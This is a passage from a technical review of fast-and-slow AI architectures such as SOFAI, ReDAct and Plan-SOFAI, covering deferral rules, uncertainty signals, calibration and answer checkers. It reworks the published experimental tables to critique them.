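The printed formula gives the opposite sign. Suppose an actual trip lost 100 points over 10 moves, scoring −1,000, and the rebuilt trip lost 50 points over 8 moves, scoring −400. The rebuilt trip is better, but subtracting its score from the actual trip's gives −600, so the reflection value is −1. Since the comparison subtracts this value from the cost, the threshold rises by 1, and the controller becomes less likely to choose the solver that has just done better. Either swapping the two scores or recording penalties as positive numbers would fix this. The error may be only a misprint, but anyone who rebuilt SOFAI from the published pseudocode would get a reflection phase that works backwards.

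*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes the procedure slightly differently. After every 25 trips, the controller reflects on the most recent 20% of those stored. It keeps each trip up to the first move that the fast solver chose and rebuilds the rest. The result runs from 0 to 1, with values near 1 meaning that the slow solver alone would have done better. Reflection can therefore lower the threshold for calling the slow solver but can never raise it above the cost. With a reflection value of 1 and a cost of 0.05, the threshold is −0.95, so the controller would call the slow solver even if its expected result were considerably worse than the fast solver's.

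### The grid experiment

For the 2025 experiments, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues randomly generated 10 grids, each with 18 penalised cells and four penalised directions of movement, and ran 500 trips in each. They built five fast solvers. One always made the move with the best record, one always moved at random, and the other three moved at random 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

The slow solver uses *multi-alternative decision field theory*, a psychological model in which preferences build up over many small steps. At each step the agent attends to one attribute, picked at random with weighted probabilities, and compares each option with the average of the others on that attribute. It adds the result to a running preference and stops when one option's preference reaches a threshold. Similar options also inhibit each other slightly. Ganapini and colleagues illustrate the model with a student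 in a cafeteria, who rates a salad 1 for taste and 5 for health, a burrito 5 and 1, and vegetable pasta 2 and 3. If the student considers taste first, the burrito gains 3.5 and the salad loses 2.5. If the student then considers health, the burrito loses 3 and the salad gains 3. Since the model keeps 90% of each earlier preference, the salad now leads by about 0.8 to 0.15.

In the grid, the options are the available moves, and the two attributes are estimates of how good each move is in the real grid and in an imaginary copy without penalties. The estimates come from running Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each move by trial and error, on both grids beforehand. So the slow solver starts with learned knowledge of the grid and the fast solver starts with none, the opposite of what one would expect from their names.

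This table gives the average reward and computing time per trip. The slow solver alone scored −208.07 and took 235.84 milliseconds throughout.

| Fast solver's share of random moves | Fast solver alone, reward | SOFAI, reward | SOFAI, time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,244.77 | −213.22 | 206.91 |
| 75% | −1,280.35 | −179.07 | 147.82 |
| 50% | −721.18 | −146.21 | 110.34 |
| 25% | −452.64 | −121.50 | 69.55 |
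| 0% | −621.68 | −156.37 | 99.61 |

With the best fast solver, SOFAI lost about 40% fewer points than the slow solver alone and took less than a third of the time. Even with a fast solver that moved at random, it nearly matched the slow solver's reward. A little randomness helped the fast solver, because the version that always repeated its best recorded move could get stuck in a loop. The fast solvers alone were quicker than SOFAI in every case, taking 0.34 to 26.28 milliseconds. With the version without randomness, SOFAI took longer routes than the slow solver alone, at 16.31 moves against 11.47. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* uses this version and describes SOFAI as better than either solver alone on length, reward and time, but its table contradicts the claims about length and time.

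SOFAI can outperform its own slow solver because the slow solver is not an optimal planner. The slow solver compromises between speed and safety and chooses its moves partly at random. A record of which of those moves turned out well can therefore be a better guide than the solver itself.

The balance between the solvers changed over the 500 trips. With the fast solver that never moved at random, SOFAI used the slow solver heavily at first, then reflection switched it between the two for about 150 trips, and after that it relied mostly on the fast solver. With the random fast solver, it kept using mostly the slow solver, and used it even more after about 250 trips. The best-performing system, with 25% random moves, hardly went through a transition because its fast solver made most of the moves almost from the start.

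Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also varied that system's risk aversion. When they raised it from 0 to 1, the slow solver's share of moves rose from 22% to 34%, the average number of broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94, and the reward improved from −201.44 to −121.50.

### What the ablation tables add

The ablation repeats the comparison with three and with four penalised directions. With four, as in the main experiment, the slow solver alone scored −157.71. SOFAI did worse in all 30 combinations of fast solver, tolerance factor and reflection setting, with a best score of −195.66. The rows below use a factor of 0.95 with reflection switched on, the closest match to the main experiment.

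| Fast solver's share of random moves | SOFAI, reward | Time (ms) | Broken constraints | Slow solver's share of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1,051.17 | 74.04 | 9.66 | 25% |
| 75% | −467.02 | 55.34 | 4.18 | 29% |
| 50% | −292.19 | 43.46 | 2.53 | 29% |
| 25% | −195.66 | 34.49 | 1.60 | 28% |
| 0% | −210.71 | 57.17 | 0.40 | 21% |
| Slow solver alone | −157.71 | 101.44 | 2.62 | 100% |

SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in all 30 combinations and broke fewer constraints in 16 of them. The trips with the fewest broken constraints were also very long. With no random moves, SOFAI broke only 0.40 constraints per trip but took about 42 moves, compared with 10 for the slow solver. Each move loses 4 points, so the extra moves account for most of the lost reward.

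With three penalised directions, the slow solver alone scored −40.26 and took 63 milliseconds. Only one SOFAI combination scored higher, by less than two points, but it took just 12 milliseconds. Its fast solver made no random moves. With 25% random moves, the same settings scored −104.10.

SOFAI beats the slow solver in the main experiment but loses to it in the ablation, and risk aversion probably explains much of the difference. The main table's best result, −121.50, and its standard deviation are identical to those at a risk aversion of 1, so the main experiment evidently used that maximum setting. The ablation can't have used it, because trust would then never exceed the risk aversion, so every move would fail the quick check and the tolerance factor would make no difference. The ablation's scores are close to those at a risk aversion of 0.

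If this is right, SOFAI gets its advantage in reward with its quick check switched off. It compares the two solvers at every move, and the comparison is good enough to send only a third of moves to the slow solver. The two-phase design, which is meant to let the controller skip that comparison, made results worse in the runs where it was active.

The averages are also less certain than they look. The slow solver's average of −208.07 has a standard deviation of 436.69, which means that many trips went well and a few went very badly. If all 5,000 trips were independent, the uncertainty in that average would be only about 6 points, and SOFAI's lead of 87 would be secure. But there were only ten grids, and trips in the same grid share a layout, a start and a goal. If trips differed mostly because their grids differed, the uncertainty would be closer to 140 points. The averages also shifted in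 the ablation, where the same slow solver, again with four penalised directions, scored 50 points better, and the fast solver without random moves went from −621.68 to −1,234.33. The group reports no results for individual grids, which would show how often SOFAI came out ahead.

The 60 combinations form 30 matched pairs, with and without reflection. Reflection improved the reward in 23 pairs and worsened it in 7, including five of the six in which the fast solver made no random moves. Most of the gains in reward were small compared with the spread between trips. Reflection also increased computing time in all 30 pairs. These results, from the tables of Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, don't support their statement that reflection consistently improved every measure at every tolerance setting.

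The grid is also small. It has 81 cells and 544 possible combinations of cell and move, so 500 trips of about ten moves each cover the useful ones many times over. The fast solver never has to generalise, because the start, goal and penalties are the same on every trip. The 2021 paper explicitly assumes that the system has enough past experience of exactly the same problem. On problems that don't repeat, the controller would have no such experience to estimate rewards from.

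The 2025 tables also lack a simpler competitor, an agent that uses reinforcement learning alone, learning by trial and error without a second solver or a controller. Ganapini and colleagues ran two such agents in 2022 and described their trips as comparable to those of SOFAI and the slow solver in length, reward and time. The slow solver's own Q-learning estimates would supply such an agent for the 2025 comparison with almost no extra work.

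### Do human-like behaviours emerge?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that three human abilities emerge in SOFAI: skill learning, adaptability and cognitive control. A behaviour can usefully be called emergent if it follows from the rules without anybody having written it into them. The three claims are not equally strong by that standard.

*Skill learning* is the shift from slow to fast solving. The controller encourages this shift by storing the slow solver's moves where the fast solver will look them up, and by penalizing the slow solver, but not the fast one, for the time it takes. The fast solver is therefore chosen whenever the two are expected to do equally well. The 2022 rule also sent every cell to the careful check until the agent had moved from it 200 times, which by itself makes early trips more deliberate than late ones. The rules don't determine how quickly the shift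 happens, or whether the fast solver ever gets good enough for it to happen, and the random fast solver shows that it can fail. The findings on these points are real, but they are about how fast a lookup table fills up.

*Adaptability* means that SOFAI relies more on a fast solver the better that solver is. The comparison step is meant to do this by weighing the expected reward of the fast move against that of the slow solver. This worked in the main experiment, where the random fast solver did little damage. It failed in the ablation, where the random solver chose about three quarters of the moves and SOFAI scored −1,051.17, nearly seven times the slow solver's loss. Adaptability seems to depend on a setting that a person has to get right.

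*Cognitive control* is the weakest case. The group defines it as the ability to recognise a high-risk situation and act more carefully. In SOFAI, a person specifies how risky the situation is by setting the risk aversion, so the system doesn't recognise the risk itself. Higher risk aversion raises the threshold for trust, increases the penalties and reduces experimentation. The drop from 1.75 broken constraints to 0.94 shows that the setting works. A test of recognition would require the system to set its own risk aversion from what it observes in the grid.

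The 2022 comparison with people, which used SOFAI's own slow solver as a stand-in for human behaviour, has the same weakness. Ganapini and colleagues compared each system's trips with the slow solver's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions. SOFAI came much closer than the fast solver alone, but this was almost inevitable because SOFAI took many of its moves from the slow solver.

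Ganapini and colleagues note that the two checks somewhat resemble UCB, a standard rule for choosing among options by their past reward plus a bonus for those the agent has seldom tried. This resemblance suggests giving the same two solvers to an ordinary learner of this kind and checking whether it also shifts from the slow solver to the fast one. If it does, the shift comes from learning which solver earns more reward, and the metacognitive controller adds nothing special to it.

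## How can the controller tell that a fast answer is wrong?

To apply the deferral rule, the controller needs p_fast, the chance that the fast answer is right. SOFAI could estimate it in the grid because every move earned a visible reward. Many systems get no such feedback and also lack a *checker*, a program or model that tests whether a proposed answer is correct. Their controllers have to look for signs of uncertainty in the fast solver itself.

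### Signals of doubt

The simplest signal is the *top-option probability*. A model that picks from a list scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The controller sends the problem to the slow solver when the highest probability falls below a threshold.

*Entropy* uses the whole distribution. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options, so it is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose two answers each have a top probability of 0.5, but the first has one alternative with the other 0.5 and the second has three alternatives that share it equally. Their entropies are 1 bit and 1.79 bits, so the second answer is more doubtful by this measure, although both are equally likely to be right if the probabilities are accurate. For routing, the top probability is the closer match to p_fast.

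A language model assigns a probability p to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, in its answer. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores based on the model's token probabilities, and a higher score means more doubt. *Sequence probability* is the sum of −log p over the tokens, *perplexity* is that sum divided by the number of tokens, and *mean token entropy* is the average entropy of the model's distribution at each token. (Perplexity usually means the exponential of this average, which ranks answers in the same order.) The first two scores can rank answers of different lengths differently. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 have a sum of 1.05 and an average of 0.11, while two tokens at 0.7 have a sum of 0.71 and an average of 0.36, so the longer answer looks more doubtful by the sum but less doubtful by the average.

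The controller can also look for disagreement. In an ensemble, several separately trained models answer the same question, and the controller uses the share that give the most common answer as its signal. A single language model can stand in for an ensemble by answering several times with some randomness. *Semantic entropy* groups those samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, so that two wordings of one answer count as agreement. Repeated sampling uses up much of the compute that a fast solver saves. If a slow call takes 20 units of compute and each fast sample takes 1, the break-even deferral rate falls from 95% with one sample to 50% with ten.

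A *verbal self-rating* takes less computation. The controller asks the model how confident it is, as a percentage or in words. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tested whether the wording of that request matters in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), using five small models with up to 7 billion parameters. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one. The three measures should have ranked the questions similarly, but the rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In 13,121 of 15,000 cases the model gave a number of 90 or more, and in 27% of those cases it passed when given the choice. Larger models may rate themselves more consistently, but a designer would have to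 test that.

The last signal is *past success on similar problems*, which SOFAI's 2025 controller uses together with the solver's confidence. It requires known outcomes and a workable definition of similarity. It can identify the kinds of problem that the fast solver handles badly, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a kind. A good part of what more complex signals detect may also be the kind of problem. Ghosh and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal state before it answers, to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 groups of factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the earliest useful probe.

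### Calibration and sensitivity

A fast solver's accuracy, calibration and sensitivity are separate properties. *Accuracy* is how often its answers are right. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. *Sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, which *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

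Suppose three fast solvers each get 70 of 100 problems right. For each one, the controller sends the problems with the 30 least confident answers to a slow solver, which gets 90% of them right.

| Solver | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 76% |
| B | 0.90 on half the answers, 0.50 on the rest, and right at those rates | 0 | 0.74 | 82% |
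| C | 0.99 on right answers, 0.95 on wrong ones | 0.28 | 1.00 | 97% |

Solver A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deferral because they are all the same, so the controller picks at random which answers to defer. Solver C is badly overconfident, but the controller still finds all of its errors.

However, Solver C works only with the right threshold. In the earlier example of the deferral rule, the controller keeps any fast answer that is at least 70% likely to be right. C's confidence is always above 70%, so a controller that took it at face value would defer nothing and accuracy would stay at 70%. Designers therefore need calibrated probabilities if they take the threshold from the formula, but only the ranking if they set it on labelled examples or choose a share of problems to defer. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can repair calibration,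 but it leaves AUROC unchanged.

Real signals show the same split between calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, after adjusting the self-ratings against labelled data. The self-ratings had the lowest ECE, at 0.037, and agreement among ten samples had the highest, at 0.070. But agreement had twice the *resolution*, which measures how far accuracy in each confidence band departs from the overall average. The self-ratings had a low ECE because they stayed near the average accuracy, much as solver A does. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, found that the signal that ranked answers best on 11 of 12 models was among the worst calibrated on several of them. It recommends choosing a signal by ranking when the aim is to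 abstain, and by calibration when a clinician will read the number.

### Typed-decision models

Laya, the fast solver in the earlier Doom example, suits this job well. It belongs to a family of typed-decision models that appeared in September 2026. These models take a description of a situation and one or more questions whose possible answers are fixed. The startup TypeSafe AI released the first prominent one, Jev, on September 14. Jev accepts yes/no questions, choices from a list and ratings on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Laya and an open family called Kev adopted the same interface, and *SOMA* (2026) also lists offerings from OpenAI and Microsoft.

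*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) explains that software can route problems by comparing a typed-decision model's confidence directly with a threshold, because the model spreads its probability over a fixed set of options and generates no text. This confidence comes with the answer, whereas measuring an ordinary language model's confidence takes extra work because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer.

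The models are also cheap. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), written by TypeSafe's founder, reports a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Independent tests of 30 models on 105 tasks in *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) support much of the case for speed. On tasks outside agent work, the largest typed-decision models matched or beat the accuracy of the faster commercial language models, with better-calibrated probabilities and a quarter of the delay. A reasoning model was the most accurate but cost about 70 times as much as a fast language model, and a price gap like that makes a cascade attractive.

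Almeida also wrote that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, but this claim needs more care. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, point out that TypeSafe compared Jev with the average of two leading language models, not with correct answers. They wrote generators that produce new questions whose answers follow from stated rules, and tested Jev, two versions of Laya and three sizes of Kev. Almost every model had a larger calibration error than chance alone would produce. Jev was usually underconfident, but the direction of the error varied between models and sometimes between questions. Jev's accuracy at assigning priorities to support tickets also ranged from 71% to 95% depending on how the same rule was worded.

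Jev still ranked its own errors at least as well as any other typed-decision model on every question in the main test, so a controller could use it with a tuned threshold. But using its probabilities directly can lead to bad decisions. In a phishing task from Sharma and colleagues, a missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so flagging any email with more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack minimizes the expected loss. Jev's top answer was right on 98% of these emails, but it was so underconfident that it gave nearly all the genuine ones more than a 4.8% chance of being attacks. The policy therefore flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of them genuine.

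In a cascade with Laya as the fast solver and Jev as the slower, better one, sending Jev the doubtful third of Laya's phishing answers closed half the accuracy gap between them, much more than random deferral did. The savings were smaller than that share suggests because each request contained several questions, and the doubtful answers were spread so widely that nearly every request still needed a call to Jev. A call with one question cost over 40% as much as a call with all the questions.

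### Does sensitivity predict the gain from deferral?

Bailo's Doom experiment, described earlier for one fast solver, tested this on many fast solvers. The 600 command questions belong to a set of 900 that he built from 42 games no model had seen in training. The signal was the probability the fast model gave its top option, and the slow solver was again Qwen3.6 with reasoning. This table shows four models with no training on the game and two with some. The last column gives the gain in accuracy over random deferral when the controller defers the 30% of questions on which the fast model is least confident.

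| Fast solver | Accuracy alone | ECE | AUROC | AUROC within a category | Accuracy at 30% | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Laya-v3 (trained) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.72 | +0.11 |
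| doomGemma (trained) | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

The base version of Laya, the fast solver described earlier, gained the most over random deferral. Kev 9B and Strands Decider were more accurate alone but gained nothing. Bailo tested each of nine untrained models with two orderings of the answer options and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between AUROC and gain. The 18 model-ordering pairs are not independent, so the correlation is less precise than it looks. Calibration was a poor guide, since the two best-calibrated untrained models (ECE 0.10) ranked only in the middle by AUROC.

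The base Laya's confidence predicts errors less well than its AUROC of 0.89 suggests. When Bailo grouped the questions by the kind of command that was correct and recomputed AUROC within each kind, it fell to 0.52, which is chance level. Laya was right on 98% of the fights and none of the exits, and its confidence was high in fights and low at exits. Its confidence therefore worked like a record of past success by type of situation. That was enough here because accuracy differed so much between types, but it would help little where the fast solver is equally good at everything.

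Part of the result also came from the test's layout. The game software lists options in a fixed order, and the correct one came first in 41% of the command questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, the base Laya's AUROC fell to 0.72 and its gain over random deferral halved to 7 points. When he also chose the model and deferral rate on separate games, the gain was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 14, compared with 13 in the original order. The pair again had no reliable advantage over the better solver alone. It scored 5 points below Qwen3.6, though the interval for that difference included zero. The experiment supports the claim that a sensitive fast solver can get close to the slow one's accuracy with 30% of its calls. Bailo measured all this offline, with the game waiting for each answer, and tested live games separately.

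### Doubt about the fast solver is only half the question

A little algebra explains both the pattern and its exceptions. If the controller defers a share r of the problems, its gain over random deferral is exactly

r × [(fast accuracy overall − fast accuracy on deferred problems) − (slow accuracy overall − slow accuracy on deferred problems)]

A sensitive signal makes the first difference large. The second difference is the loss from sending the slow solver harder problems than usual, which the fast solver's confidence doesn't directly measure.

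In *ThinkJev* (2026), the controller sends a decision to a thinking mode when the fast mode's confidence is low. It did so for over 97% of the problems in each of three groups: date comparisons, multi-step arithmetic and chess puzzles. Thinking raised accuracy from 35.5% to 99.0% on date comparisons and from 37.5% to 100% on arithmetic. On chess puzzles, the fast mode's low confidence was justified, but thinking raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%.

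Sometimes deferring to the slow solver makes results worse. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a larger model corrected the small one on 37 of 1,218 test questions but was wrong on 100 that the small one got right. In one version of the test, deferring 10% of answers lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the best deferral rate depended on the type of error the models were looking for. Results were best for three types when the first model deferred 20 to 30% of items, but for another type any deferral made them worse. A designer can catch such cases by running both solvers on a labelled sample of each type of problem before setting a threshold.

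### ReDAct: deferring single steps of an agent's task

ReDAct applies the same idea to agents that act over many steps. A small language model reasons about the situation, then picks an action in a separate call. If the small model's uncertainty about that action exceeds a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's. The small model also writes out its reasoning, so it counts as a fast solver only because it is cheaper to run.

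To choose a signal for detecting mistakes, Piatrashyn and colleagues first ran a small model, Qwen3-80B, on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent might have to find an egg, heat it and put it on a table. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged each of the 2,411 steps and marked 856 as mistakes. Mean token entropy over the action had the best AUROC at 0.71, followed by sequence probability at 0.70 and perplexity at 0.68. These three probability signals need only one run of the model. The other twelve signals relied on repeated samples, which take more computation, and scored between 0.55 and 0.67. The probability signals did worse when computed over the reasoning text, with scores as low as 0.60. None of the signals was strong, and the scores depend on GPT-5.2's judgment of what counts as a mistake.

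To set the threshold, Piatrashyn and colleagues fixed a target of five large-model calls per task. They considered every doubt score from the 100 calibration tasks as a threshold and kept the one that would have triggered closest to five calls on average. This method requires no labels and no calls to the large model. A flaw they acknowledge is that once the large model starts acting, the agent ends up in different situations and the scores shift. In the main test, the system made about 3.6 calls per task instead of five. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with deferral switched on.

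They then ran 400 ALFWorld tasks, each with a limit of 50 steps. The small model alone succeeded on 68.3% of them and GPT-5.2 alone on 78.3%. The combined system, using perplexity as the signal, succeeded on 80.8%. It made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, about 15% of the 9,898 made when GPT-5.2 worked alone. The combined system cost $16.25 to run, compared with $9.22 for the small model alone and $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone.

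Deferring steps at random scored 77.0%, achieving about 70% of this improvement over the small model. The remaining 3.8 points are only slightly more than one standard error, so this comparison alone can't establish that the signal helped, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferral by doubt beat random deferral in every combination of models and tasks. Random deferral was also cheaper, at $14.15, because the small model's doubt grew as it continued down a wrong path, so deferral by doubt made more of its calls late in a task, when the prompt was longer.

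In the second set of tasks, run in a simulator called MiniGrid, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The small model succeeded 85.5% of the time. Deferring to GPT-5.2 at random raised this to 93.0%, and deferring based on perplexity raised it to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%, so ReDAct matches the large model in ALFWorld but not in MiniGrid. The saving also depends on the small model's price. With Llama3.3-70B as the small model, the ALFWorld tasks cost $30.76, only about a third less than with GPT-5.2 alone.

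### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

All of these methods depend on the fast solver's confidence falling when its accuracy falls. This may not happen on inputs unlike those used to train the model or set the threshold. The fast solver then gives wrong answers with high confidence, and the controller accepts them at any reasonable threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee on the error rate does not apply to such inputs, because it covers only new inputs drawn from the same source as the labelled examples.

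Sharma and colleagues produced this failure in Jev by making small changes to support tickets. In one test they deleted the line that gave the customer's tier, so that two priority levels fitted the ticket equally well. A calibrated model would put about half its probability on each. Jev put an average of 0.89 on one level, while the Kev models gave their top level 0.28 to 0.51. In another test they removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. Jev's average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. Its confidence separated these 54 impossible questions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.77, the lowest of the six models.

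*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 15 image models on satellite data with added disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. The models' confidence tracked correctness on clean images but was not a reliable basis for deferral on the altered ones. On strongly altered images, the models were confidently wrong on an average of 9.9% of test samples. The rate was 14% for models pretrained on satellite images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Few researchers have run this test on complete cascades, and *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) described the reliability of confidence-based routing on such inputs as largely unexplored in August 2026.

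One remedy is to let the fast solver reject every option. When Sharma and colleagues added "none of the above" to the impossible questions, the Kev models and one version of Laya chose it at least 93% of the time, but the other version of Laya chose it 76% of the time and Jev only 56%. This doesn't help when a ticket is missing a line, because every option still looks plausible.

The controller can also measure how familiar a problem is, separately from the fast solver's confidence. SOFAI's 2022 controller did this crudely by giving every rarely visited cell the careful check, however confident the fast solver was. For text or images, a controller could compare a new input with inputs on which the fast solver has a track record. This should catch a cloudy satellite image more easily than a support ticket that differs from a thousand others only by a missing line.

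A third way is an audit, in which the controller sends a small random share of the fast solver's confident answers to the slow solver and tracks how often the two disagree. If a slow call takes 20 units of time or compute, auditing 1% of problems adds an average of 0.2 units per problem. The audit corrects few individual answers, and some disagreements will be the slow solver's mistakes, but the operator can treat a rising disagreement rate as a sign that the threshold no longer works. SOFAI's reflection phase can serve as an audit because it replays whole trips with the slow solver, including moves that passed the quick check. The random choice in SOFAI's 2025 rule never applies to those moves, so it can't be used this way.

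## What is gained when the fast answer can be checked?

A controller that relies on the fast solver's confidence can only guess whether an answer is right. For some problems, a program can test the answer instead. It can simulate a plan to check whether the plan reaches the goal, run repaired code against a test suite, or search a coloured graph for connected points that share a colour. Testing an answer often takes far less computation than finding one, so the controller can test the answer to every problem of this kind.

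If the checker never errs, p_fast no longer has to be estimated, because it is 1 when the fast answer passes and 0 when it fails. In the earlier worked example, the fast solver uses 1 unit per problem and gets 700 of 1,000 right, and a slow call uses 20 units. A controller with a perfect checker keeps those 700 answers and defers the other 300. It reaches 97% accuracy if the two solvers' errors are unrelated and 91% if they overlap, the same as the perfect selector. The controller uses 7 units per problem plus the checks, while the perfect selector uses 6.4 if the errors are unrelated and 5.2 if they overlap. The controller uses more because it also defers problems that the slow solver will fail.

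A checker also makes it worth running the fast solver again, since the controller can keep the first answer that passes. If c_fast includes the check, another attempt is worthwhile on average when its chance of success is above c_fast/c_slow, because every success saves a slow call. In the example, that threshold is 5%.

The chance that another attempt will succeed shrinks with every failure, because the problems that remain are the hard ones. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. It solved 16% in one attempt. When they repeated the same prompt until a checking program accepted an answer, it solved 40% within 15 attempts and 44% within 25. If GPT-4 had had a 16% chance of solving each graph on every attempt, it would have solved 93%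 within 15. It evidently had very little chance on about half of the graphs, however often it tried.

The checker also has to be reliable. When GPT-4 judged its own colourings and retried, its score fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, which explains most of the drop. It also accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a solver that proposed 15 wrong answers to one problem would get at least one accepted about 64% of the time. A checker that is good enough for a single answer can therefore be too weak for a retry loop, and this also applies to trained models that score answers.

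Many checkers can also confirm only some kinds of answer. A simulator can verify a plan, but it can't verify that no plan exists. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, changed 100 planning problems to make their goals impossible. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A simulator would reject all 54 plans, but it could not verify the 27 correct answers. On an impossible problem, a retry loop would either use up its attempts or have to accept the model's answer unchecked.

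### Plan-SOFAI: reusing and checking plans

*Fast and Slow Planning* applies the SOFAI design to planning in a system called Plan-SOFAI. Its classical problems come from Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. Its epistemic problems come from Coin in the Box, where several agents are in two rooms, one of which holds a locked box with a coin inside. Only one agent has the key. Agents can move, open the box, peek, announce what they saw, or change whether another agent is paying attention. A goal might be that one agent knows which side of the coin is up and another knows that the first one knows. The search is much slower because the planner has to track what every agent believes about the others.

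One kind of fast solver finds the most similar solved problem from the same domain and returns that problem's plan unchanged, with the similarity as its confidence. Plan-SOFAI measures similarity in two ways. The *Jaccard* measure treats each problem's starting state and goal as a set of facts and divides the number of shared facts by the number of distinct facts. Two problems with six facts each, four of them shared, score 4/8, or 0.5. The *Levenshtein* measure writes both problems as text and counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

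The other fast solver, Plansformer, is a language model for code that the group had fine-tuned on planning problems and their solutions. It writes a new plan, and its confidence is based on the probabilities of the tokens in that plan. The epistemic problems exceed its input limit of 512 tokens.

The checker simulates the proposed plan and scores it by the share of goals it achieves, so a plan that achieves three of four goals scores 0.75. By default, Plan-SOFAI accepts any plan that scores at least 0.5. The controller's algorithm predates the 2025 grid rule and is related to it. With default settings, the algorithm works as follows.

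1. If the system has solved at least 20 problems in the domain, the controller multiplies the fast solver's confidence by the average score of that solver's past plans. (It skips this discount until the fast solver has 20 plans on record.) If the result is at least 0.6, the controller returns the plan as long as it achieves half the goals, and otherwise calls the planner.
2. If confidence is too low or experience too short, the controller works out the same cost ratio as in the grid, taking the planner's expected time from past problems of similar difficulty. If the ratio is above 1, it falls back on the fast plan, provided that the plan achieves half the goals.
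3. In 4% of the remaining cases, it tries the fast plan anyway to give the fast solver more experience.
4. Otherwise, it calls the planner if the fast plan achieves less than half the goals. If the plan does better than that, it calls the planner only when 1 − 0.4 × cost is greater than the plan's score times the fast solver's past average.

Suppose the planner usually needs 24 of the 60 seconds left, or 0.4 of the time, so the left side of the last comparison is 0.84. If the fast plan achieves three of four goals and its solver has a past average of 0.9, the right side is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. This is lower, so the controller calls the planner. If the planner runs out of time, the system still returns the fast plan.

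This rule underuses the checker. If the fast plan achieves every goal but the solver's past average is 0.8, the right side is 0.8 and the controller calls the planner, even though the simulation has shown that the plan works. Discounting by past performance makes sense for confidence, which is an estimate, but not for the score, which is measured. The planner might find a shorter plan, but length isn't part of the rule. The first step has the opposite fault, because it returns a half-successful plan from a confident solver regardless of what the planner could do. Simulating first and keeping any plan that achieves every goal would avoid the needless calls to the planner.

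Each setting has only one slow planner, FastDownward for classical problems and EFP 2.0 for epistemic ones, so the controller never has to choose between slow planners. The group was working on a version with two epistemic planners.

### What the planning results show

The group tested Plan-SOFAI on 700 Blocksworld problems with 4 to 13 blocks and a limit of 60 seconds each, and on 240 epistemic problems with a limit of 90 seconds each. The memory started with 25 solved problems in the Blocksworld test and none in the epistemic one. In this table, "solved" means the plan achieved at least about half the goals. Problems without a plan count as zero in the average share of goals. The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its averages.

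| System | Solved | Average time (s) | Average share of goals | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classical (700 problems)** | | | | |
| FastDownward alone | 586 | 12.3 | 0.84 | 586 |
| Reuse by Jaccard | 593 | 11.6 | 0.79 | at most 520 |
| Plansformer | 671 | 18.7 | 0.89 | at most 582 |
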